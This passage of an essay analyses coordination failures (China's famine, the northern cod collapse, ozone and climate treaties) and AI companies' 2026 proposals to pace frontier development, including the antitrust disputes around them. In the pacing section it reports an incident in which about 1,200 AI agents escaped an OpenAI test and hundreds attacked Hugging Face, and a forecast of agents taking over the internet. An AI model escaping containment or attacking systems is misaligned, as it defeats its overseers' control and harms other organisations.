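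The harvest then fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959 and 143 million in 1960. Yet the state took nearly 40% of the harvest in 1959, up from about 25% in 1957. These shares include grain that it later sold back to villages.

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found evidence of competition among officials by comparing provinces. Some provincial leaders were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee and could still hope for promotion to full membership. They took more excess grain from farmers than leaders who were full members and had much less chance of rising further. The leader's rank accounted for about 17% of the excess death rate, which is a substantial effect for a single step in a career, though most of the deaths had other causes.

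The central government was partly to blame for its own ignorance. Villagers had always hidden some grain from the state, so early in 1959 the party began a campaign against concealment. When villages reported that they had run out of food, officials could take this as proof that they were hiding it, because a village with full stores would have said the same thing. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him and started a purge of "rightists", which showed officials everywhere that they could be punished for honest reports.

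By then the government had cut its figure for the 1958 harvest to 250 million tonnes, so it knew the early reports were wrong. It still exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, enough to feed 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

An independent count of the harvest could have prevented much of the overcollection in the first year. After the summer of 1959, better figures would have saved lives only if the leaders had been willing to act on them. In 1961 they finally acted, importing grain and taking less from the villages, and the famine began to ease. Harvests had also shrunk for reasons other than hidden information. The communes had given farmers less reason to work, the state had moved millions of them into steelmaking and construction, and the weather was poor in some regions.

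Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, add a cause that doesn't require anyone to lie. They found that during the famine, rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of what happens in normal years. They argue that this happened because the state set each region's quota in advance from its expected harvest and took a larger share from productive regions. When harvests fell, the state couldn't adjust the quotas in time, so the regions that normally had a surplus lost the most.

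The famine is evidence that putting one authority in charge may not end destructive competition. Officials who can't compete for customers may compete for the authority's approval instead, and nobody outside the hierarchy can correct the reports they send up.

### The collapse of the northern cod

For centuries, fishing boats off Newfoundland and Labrador rarely caught more than 300,000 tonnes of cod a year. Large factory trawlers from Europe and the Soviet Union arrived in the 1950s, and the catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Most of the fish lived in international waters, where any fleet that held back would have left more for the others, much as in Hardin's open pasture. By the mid-1970s the catch had fallen below 200,000 tonnes.

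In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, which contained nearly the whole stock of northern cod. It sent most foreign fleets away and set a yearly quota. Its scientists aimed for a catch of about a fifth of the fish each year, which should have let the stock recover. By 1992 almost no fish were left to catch. The government closed the fishery that July, and some 30,000 people lost their work.

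The quotas were too high because the scientists greatly overestimated the number of fish. They relied partly on how much cod the trawlers caught per hour. But cod gather in dense shoals, and trawler captains with sonar can find the shoals that remain. If five out of ten shoals disappear, a good captain may still fill the nets just as quickly, so the catch per hour hardly changes.

Overestimating a fish stock can ruin a sensible plan. Suppose a stock grows by 25% a year before fishing, and the fleet then takes 20%. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the stock stays the same size. If scientists believe there are twice as many fish as there are, a quota of 20% of their estimate is 40% of the actual stock. The stock then shrinks to 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 of its size every year, and after five years only 24% is left.

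Fishermen who worked close to shore with fixed traps couldn't follow the shoals, and their catches fell during the 1980s. They complained that the trawlers were taking too much. But they would have gained from smaller trawler quotas whatever the state of the stock, so officials had a reason to discount their complaints.

In 1989 the scientists sharply lowered their estimates and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister cut the quota only from 266,000 to 235,000 tonnes, because a deeper cut would have put many people out of work at once. As in China, the people in charge received better information before the end but didn't act on it fully.

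If Canada had known the size of the cod stock from 1977 and kept to its own target, fishing alone probably wouldn't have destroyed the stock. Researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse was due to unusually cold water in the early 1990s and a decline in capelin, the small fish that cod eat. Canada expected the closure to last two years, but the commercial fishery didn't fully reopen until 2024, with a quota of only 18,000 tonnes. The slow recovery suggests that something besides fishing had changed.

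Norway and the Soviet Union shared another large cod stock, in the Barents Sea, which also declined in the 1980s. They cut the joint quota by nearly half for 1990, and the stock recovered within a few years. The two Cold War rivals did better than Canada, which had almost complete control of its stock, though ocean conditions may have been more favorable in the Barents Sea. The comparison still shows that ending open access was not enough to save the Canadian cod and is not always necessary for a stock to recover.

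### Comparing the cases

| Disaster | Main process | Would removing it have prevented the harm? | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Hidden quality, and competition between agencies and between lenders | Probably not, but the crisis would have been smaller | Why so many people expected house prices to keep rising |
| Soviet biological weapons | Hidden action between rival states | Perhaps in part, with very intrusive inspections | Why the United States stopped without inspections |
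| Chinese famine | False reports from officials competing for promotion | Largely, if leaders had acted on true figures | Why harvests fell, and why leaders punished honesty |
| Northern cod | Open access until 1977, then overestimates of the stock | Probably, if ministers had followed the scientists' advice | Why the stock took so long to recover |

All four cases involved hidden or mistaken information, while competition between firms or states was not decisive by itself in any of them. In three of the four, a single authority could have imposed a common rule but either didn't or imposed a harmful one. The cases fit Schmachtenberger's claim about shared causes loosely at best, because he treats rivalry as the main cause, and what decision-makers didn't know or wouldn't hear mattered at least as much here.

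Four disasters can't establish even that much with confidence. All of them are well known partly because they illustrate these processes so clearly, and a list of the deadliest disasters would have included the world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Countrywide's executives, Peng Dehuai and the inshore fishermen were right, but a fair test would also include people who warned just as urgently of dangers that never arrived.

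The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody has counted the cases in which similar pressures did no great harm. If 80% of large organisations had severe problems with hidden information, and these problems made none of them more dangerous, there would still be a 41% chance that four disasters picked at random would all show them.

Comparisons within a case are more informative, because they include instances where less harm occurred. Kung and Chen compared Chinese provinces that had ambitious leaders with provinces that didn't, and Griffin and colleagues compared CDOs on which the agencies' models agreed and CDOs on which they differed. In both studies, more competitive pressure went with worse results. The only such comparison for the Soviet programme is the United States, which had no more assurance than its rival and gave up its weapons anyway.

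## Whether rivals can restrain themselves without an authority above them

Nuclear powers have no common government, and AI companies in different countries answer to different governments. Such rivals can jointly restrain themselves only if each believes the others will keep their word. People often keep agreements that nobody enforces, usually because they expect to deal with each other again.

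### When the future outweighs the gain from cheating

Suppose two firms decide each year whether to keep an agreement on precautions. If both keep it, each earns 3, and if both break it, each earns 1. If only one breaks it, that firm earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each year's choice, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the two firms threaten permanent retaliation, as the five chemical firms did when they met every year. Let d be the discount factor, meaning how much a payoff of 1 next year is worth to a firm today. It is low if the firm is impatient or doubts that the two will still be dealing with each other next year.

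- A firm that always keeps the agreement earns 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d).
- A firm that breaks it earns 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which adds up to 5 + d/(1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as profitable as breaking it if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so the discount factor d must be at least one half. Many firms would easily meet this condition. For example, a firm that discounts future profits at 10% a year and sees a 10% chance each year that the dealings will end has a discount factor of about 0.82.

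Slow detection makes the condition for cooperation harder to meet. If the other firm takes k years to notice, the cheat earns 5 in each of those years, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/2. A firm with a discount factor of 0.82 keeps the agreement if its rival detects cheating within three years, but not if detection takes four.

False alarms make cooperation harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose the same payoffs apply in a group where each firm has a 1% chance each year of seeming to cheat when it hasn't, and a single alarm ends cooperation for good. Firms will cooperate only if the discount factor multiplied by the chance of a year without alarms is at least one half. Two firms get through a year without an alarm 98% of the time, so they need to be only slightly more patient than they would be without false alarms. With 69 firms the chance falls just below 50%, and no amount of patience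 is enough. The firms could forgive a suspected cheat after a few years, but the milder punishment would also deter cheating less.

Repeated dealings restrain rivals least when cheating can win a prize so decisive that the loser can never retaliate, because the threat of future punishment then disappears. The firm with a discount factor of 0.82 values permanent cooperation at about 16.5, so it would cheat for any larger prize it was certain to win. To resist a prize of 100, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.97. Repeated dealings are therefore a good reason to expect restraint over fishing quotas, but a much weaker one in a race for a technology that might settle the contest.

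### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study a less drastic race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, finished in September 2026, shortly after several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed between those extremes. While the leading firm is ahead of the threshold, and only then, a disaster can happen at any time. It would end both firms' profits for good.

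Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In an invented example, a firm at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, so if both race, both profits grow by 10% a year. The threshold moves at half of full speed. If both firms keep level with it, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, both profits grow by 5% a year. Both firms discount the future at 15% a year.

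Pacing forever is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + h) times that profit, where h is the hazard rate beyond the threshold, assumed constant.

| Hazard rate beyond the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which patterns can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 7% a year | 8.3 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
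| 12% a year | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

The lower boundary is 5%, where the extra growth from racing just offsets the danger. Below it, a firm that races is guaranteed at least what it would get if both raced, because it only gains when its rival slows down. No promise or threat can then keep both firms pacing forever.

When the hazard rate is between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace, and each will do so if it expects the other to. But a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what gains little by slowing down. If it is slightly ahead, slowing to the threshold speed keeps everyone safe only until its rival catches up, and in the meantime the firm gives up 10 percentage points of growth. It would accept that only if the hazard rate were above 10%.

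Above this upper boundary, a firm that is ahead does better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never will. Always racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

Only the middle region is a coordination trap. As in the stag hunt, reassurance may be enough for the firms to escape it. Gan's companies could not escape this way because they fixed their pace at the start, which is one reason a common rule made such a large difference there.

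When the danger is low, the firms aren't in a trap, because they would turn down a binding agreement to pace even if somebody offered to enforce it. Yet a hazard rate of 3% a year means an even chance of disaster within about 23 years, and Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. People who would lose their lives might consider the danger very high. Better coordination between the firms would not protect these outsiders, as in the example of the five chemical firms for which the night watch had become too expensive.

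Faster safety research can move firms from one region to another, because firms then lose less by pacing. If the threshold moved at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%. Firms facing a 3% hazard rate could then agree to pace, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at 7%.

An agreement that both firms would have welcomed early in a race can become unattractive to both later. Firms already past the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. At a hazard rate of 7%, they would rather keep racing if the wait is longer than about 1.7 years, while at 12% they would wait up to 3.9 years.

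### What rivals can't see

Pacing gets harder if a firm can hide its progress. In another version of the model, each firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm can race in secret during the delay. Its rival will start racing too when it finds out, but the first firm keeps the lead it built.

In the invented example, with a hazard rate of 7%, the threat of a renewed race is enough to keep both firms pacing if the delay is at most about 4.7 years. The longest tolerable delay falls to one year at 5.5% and about ten weeks at 5.1%. The delay matters only in the middle region, between 5% and 10%, because permanent pacing is impossible at lower rates and possible with any delay at higher ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal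 research. The research organisation METR already does some work of this kind.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But the teams in that model choose a level of safety once and can never respond to each other. When firms can change course, seeing a rival's progress also lets them punish cheating, which makes promises more credible. Openness is therefore most useful to firms that already have an agreement to protect.

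*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart once they stop and that create danger only by advancing further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. They may go further than a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. If each firm learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain eventually.

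The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational rather than the type that never stops. In a version where both firms would gain from stopping at once, low trust always leads to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, faster news can make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. This can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, and that equilibrium returns only if news travels even faster.

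The models in both papers have only two firms, and both firms know exactly how the danger grows. Real companies disagree about what is safe, so a company that honestly believes it is keeping to the agreed pace could look like a cheat to its rivals.

### Communities that manage their own resources

The best evidence that rivals can restrain themselves without an authority above them comes from Elinor Ostrom. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed, some for centuries.

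In the early 1970s, the hundred or so fishers who worked from Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets. They listed all the places and began to assign them by lot each September. Each boat then moved to the next place every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. Cheating was hard to hide because a fisher who found another boat in their assigned place would complain at once. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could check this by counting cows.

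Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common.

- Everyone knew who had a right to the resource and where it ended.
- The rules suited local conditions.
- Most of the people who had to follow the rules could help to change them.
- The people who checked on users were users themselves or answered to them.
- Penalties began small and rose for repeated offences.
- Users had a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
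- The government let them make their own rules.
- Large systems consisted of smaller ones, each with its own organisation.

Several of these conditions address the weaknesses of repeated play. Clear boundaries keep outsiders from taking what the others have saved. Neighbours who watch each other detect cheats sooner. Small first penalties keep one mistake or false alarm from ending cooperation. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, participants who couldn't communicate took too much from a shared resource. When participants were allowed to talk, they took less and earned more, even though nobody could enforce their promises.

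Elinor Ostrom's cases weren't a random sample, and some of them failed. The successes depended partly on an authority above the users. Californian water companies draining the same underground basin reached their agreements with the help of courts and state laws. Communities found good rules through trial and error, and their failures, though painful, left them able to try again.

Ostrom was cautious about applying these lessons to the whole world. In a 1999 article in *Science*, she and four colleagues pointed out that global agreements involve far more people with less in common, that states can refuse to join, and that humanity has only one planet on which to experiment. States sometimes manage something similar on a smaller scale. Norway and the Soviet Union did so with cod in the Barents Sea, where they could count the fish each year and correct the quota. Rivals developing a technology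 that might cause a single, final disaster would have no chance to correct their mistakes afterward.

### The case for a world authority

Nick Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from the lack of a common government. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if nuclear explosions had required only glass, metal and an electric current, somebody would sooner or later have destroyed a city, and others would have destroyed more.

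Some black balls would be dangerous because of rivalry between states. For example, a new weapon might let whichever side attacks first destroy the other without retaliation. Even if both sides preferred peace, each would have reason to attack for fear that the other would. Bostrom thinks a world that could survive any black ball would need much more effective policing, possibly with constant surveillance of everyone, and a global authority strong enough to settle conflicts between states. He argues that nobody can be confident the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't claim to know that it contains one.

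A global authority with such powers would itself be a catastrophic risk. Citizens of a tyranny can sometimes flee abroad or get help from a rival state, but under a world government they could do neither. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He would raise this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number never fell.

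These guesses allow only a rough comparison. A difference of 25 percentage points over a thousand years is about 0.03% a year, while Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk over a century is about 0.18% a year. On these figures, someone who considers lasting tyranny exactly as bad as extinction should accept a world government if it could remove a fifth of the existential risk. That makes Bostrom's proposal harder to dismiss. But states that share power can still create a world government later, while the subjects of a lasting tyranny can't go back. So it makes sense to try weaker measures first, or to give an authority only the power to stop something, as Buterin proposes for AI chips.

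Governments have seriously discussed a world authority over atomic energy. In 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body should control all dangerous atomic work. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support. Such support wasn't enough to get Baruch's plan adopted. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first. Each would have had to give up something important before it could be sure the other would do its part. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

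### The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols

Treaties fall between village rules and a world government, and they can have very different results. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it, and the ozone layer is recovering. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5%. The United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising.

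Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, traces the difference mainly to what the United States expected to gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the following estimates for Montreal, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Every country follows the protocol | Only the United States does |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 21 |

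Most of the benefit of cutting CFCs came from preventing skin cancer. The United States would have gained from cutting them even if no other country did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It still had good reason to want a treaty. Scientists expected 50% of the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 without any controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and about 1% under the Montreal Protocol.

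Sunstein cites an influential estimate that the Kyoto treaty would most likely cost the United States $325 billion. Some of the best-known studies of the time suggested that the country would lose even if every party complied. Months before the negotiators met in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Other analysts thought the studies greatly underestimated the damage from climate change. But the decision depended on the perceived costs and benefits, which put the United States in much the same position as Fudenberg and Koh's firms when the danger is low.

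Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that conditions for solving the ozone problem were unusually favourable, partly because the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes. But he thinks protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, and that the treaty's design made a large difference. A successful treaty has to get countries to join and comply while requiring substantial cuts. A treaty can easily achieve one or two of these by sacrificing the rest.

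The Montreal Protocol used a threat and a payment to get countries to take part. Its members agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out, which was to keep production from moving to countries without limits (economists call this leakage). The threat worked so well that members never had to act on it. Developing countries had more time to make their cuts, and a fund paid their extra costs. By July 2007 rich countries had put $2.27 billion into the fund.

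The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable threat or payment. Canada ratified it and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25% above that level. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a generous limit for that period before agreeing to it, so the penalty depended on its own consent. Canada announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing from the protocol.

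Punishment works better when the victim of cheating can benefit from imposing it. In 2002 the United States put illegal tariffs on imported steel. World trade rules let the European Union respond with its own tariffs, and it chose products such as Florida oranges, shortly before an election in which Florida would matter. The United States dropped its tariffs before the European ones took effect. But a country that punished another's carbon emissions by emitting more itself would also harm everybody else. Barrett concludes that agreements to protect something the whole world shares are much harder to enforce than trade agreements.

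Trade restrictions may not solve this for climate change. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but carbon emissions leave no trace in the finished product. Montreal's negotiators had considered also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and gave up the idea as impracticable. Barrett therefore recommends a separate climate agreement for each gas or industry, enforced by whatever means suit it. Many ozone-destroying gases also warm the planet, and by one estimate he cites, Montreal had already cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto set out to do. This is a good argument for tackling dangers one at a time, at least where each has its own producers and substitutes.

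Violations of the Montreal Protocol were also easier to detect than secret research would be. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The cheating went on for years, but other countries could measure the gas in the air without anyone's permission.

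### Technology in return for restraint

Montreal's fund paid countries that had little to gain from the treaty by themselves. The leader in a technology race might try to buy a rival's restraint in the same way. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that sharing technology can work when paying money wouldn't. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries to run them safely.)

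Suppose a leader pays a rival every year to stay out of the race. As the leader's research advances, the rival falls further behind until it could no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal from the start or enter the race while it still has a chance. If the leader shares some of its discoveries instead, the rival keeps up well enough to remain a threat, so the leader still has a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

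When the advantage of winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two rivals is neither too small nor too large. A rival that is close behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead can win without conceding anything. Within that range, the bargain doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

Sharing may also make a desperate rival less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two sides are very hostile and the weaker one isn't far behind, the weaker side will cut corners on safety for a chance to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If hostility is milder or the rival is much weaker, catching up can raise the risk, because the rival holds back from the risky technology until then.

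The historical model for this bargain is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though many countries also had less need for nuclear weapons because a powerful ally protected them.

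Help with civilian nuclear technology can also bring a country closer to a weapon. India, which never joined the treaty, used a research reactor that Canada had supplied to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The bargain is safest when the leader can share something valuable without also teaching the rival how to make a weapon. That is difficult with reactors and would be harder with a general-purpose technology such as AI, because the same methods can serve medicine and weapons.

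The bargain also leaves the leader free to continue. It can turn a race between two states into a project run by one, which removes one source of accidents, the pressure of a close rival. But if the technology is dangerous no matter who has it, the leader still has to decide how fast to go, and the rival has given up much of its influence over that decision.

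## The AI companies' attempt to slow down together

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies agreed publicly that their industry should slow down. Nobody yet knows whether it will, but much of the attempt is documented, so it is unusually easy to see how competition, hidden information and a coordination trap affect the same few companies.

### Promises that depend on rivals

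The companies' own safety policies show signs of competitive pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment. It also promised to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected as soon as the clause appeared.

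Such a clause could in principle keep safeguards in place. A rival gains less by dropping its safeguards if it expects OpenAI to do the same, much as the threat of retaliation deters cheating in a repeated game. But the clause can also spread one company's lapse to the others. Suppose each of five companies has a 5% chance per year of dropping a safeguard for its own reasons. If they act independently, an average of 0.25 companies drop it in a year. If the others all follow the first company to drop it, there is a 23% chance that all five do so in a year, and the average rises to 1.1.

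The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so once a rival has released such a model, OpenAI adds little risk by relaxing its own safeguards. This resembles Polborn's model, in which only the least careful player matters. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its AI, each company's system can fail separately, and every relaxed safeguard adds to the risk.

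In February 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks (Anthropic 2026). The research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some safeguards the company had presented as commitments it would keep on its own are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will "strive to advance" these recommendations but doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally or unconditionally. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable models provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. The policy also has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

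One would expect this from a company that considers certain precautions too burdensome unless its rivals take them too. It doesn't prove that competition caused the change, since a company can also drop a promise because it proved impractical. Anthropic still commits to some safeguards regardless of what other companies do. In April it strengthened outside checks by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, request external reviews of its risk reports (Anthropic lists the change in its policy log).

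### A proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried by an incident two months earlier, in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and hundreds of them attacked another company, Hugging Face. He was also worried that AI had begun to help build its successors and that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

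Amodei doesn't want to stop training models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one might behave. He believes even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and it reports incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
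- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei expects them to need government support for this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

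The evaluators address hidden action, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest them for the same reason. Limits on speed address competition itself. Amodei seems to think that reassurance alone won't be enough. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

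Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and that both Anthropic and xAI were raising money to expand. A company gives up little by saying that everyone should slow down if it doesn't have to slow down first.

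### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see a pact to improve products more slowly as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exceptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety measures.

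Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement, and hope to represent other customers too. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their case rests almost entirely on the companies' public statements. Two days after Amodei asked for a waiver, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

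The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and sincerity may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to prevent competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants. That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

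The lawsuit could make a stag hunt harder to escape, because the plaintiffs use the companies' assurances to each other as evidence. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to a company but carries a 20% chance of damages of 6, which the court would triple to 18. The expected penalty of 3.6 exceeds the benefit, so the company stays out. If Congress removed only the tripling, the expected penalty would fall to 1.2 and the company would join. A speed limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, because companies could obey it without making agreements with each other.

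### Cartel or common rule

Many critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether the exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

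A safety pact is hard to tell from a cartel because in both cases competitors agree to do less. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year before training costs and spend 8 on training new models, mostly to keep up with each other. If they agree to halve that spending, each company's profit rises from 2 to 6, whether or not AI is dangerous. In the earlier two-firm example of pacing, racing would be worth 20 times a firm's current profit if there were no danger and pacing only 10 times, so those firms would agree to slow down only because of the danger. An antitrust official would have to find out which example is closer to reality, and the companies know much more about that than the official does.

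Il Foglio thinks Anthropic is trying to raise its rivals' costs by accepting a burden and then asking governments to impose it on everyone else. The cost of evaluators shows how this could work. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales but 40% for one with $500 million. A rule that covered only frontier developers would spare most small companies, but any that wanted to reach the frontier would still have to pay this cost.

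The magazine also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. Accenture's position is closer to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, because Anthropic pays it. Both connections are good reasons to let somebody other than the developer choose the evaluators, though neither shows that an evaluator has been lenient.

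Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but thinks the industry shouldn't police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead, and Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies wouldn't have to sacrifice their commercial position. This makes a common rule acceptable to companies that would refuse to slow down alone, but it also makes the proposal look like a cartel.

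At the end of November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for legislation. He calls for risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want companies to escape liability just because they complied with a federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages and agrees with them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These terms would expose Anthropic to more regulation and lawsuits than a company seeking shelter from the law would want, but they don't address the complaint about the cost of entering the market.

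Anthropic has also slowed down a little by itself. In a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model "by at least six weeks" to improve security and alignment. This is evidence that a leading company will accept some delay without a common rule, but six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two he had hoped for.

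### The White House Accord

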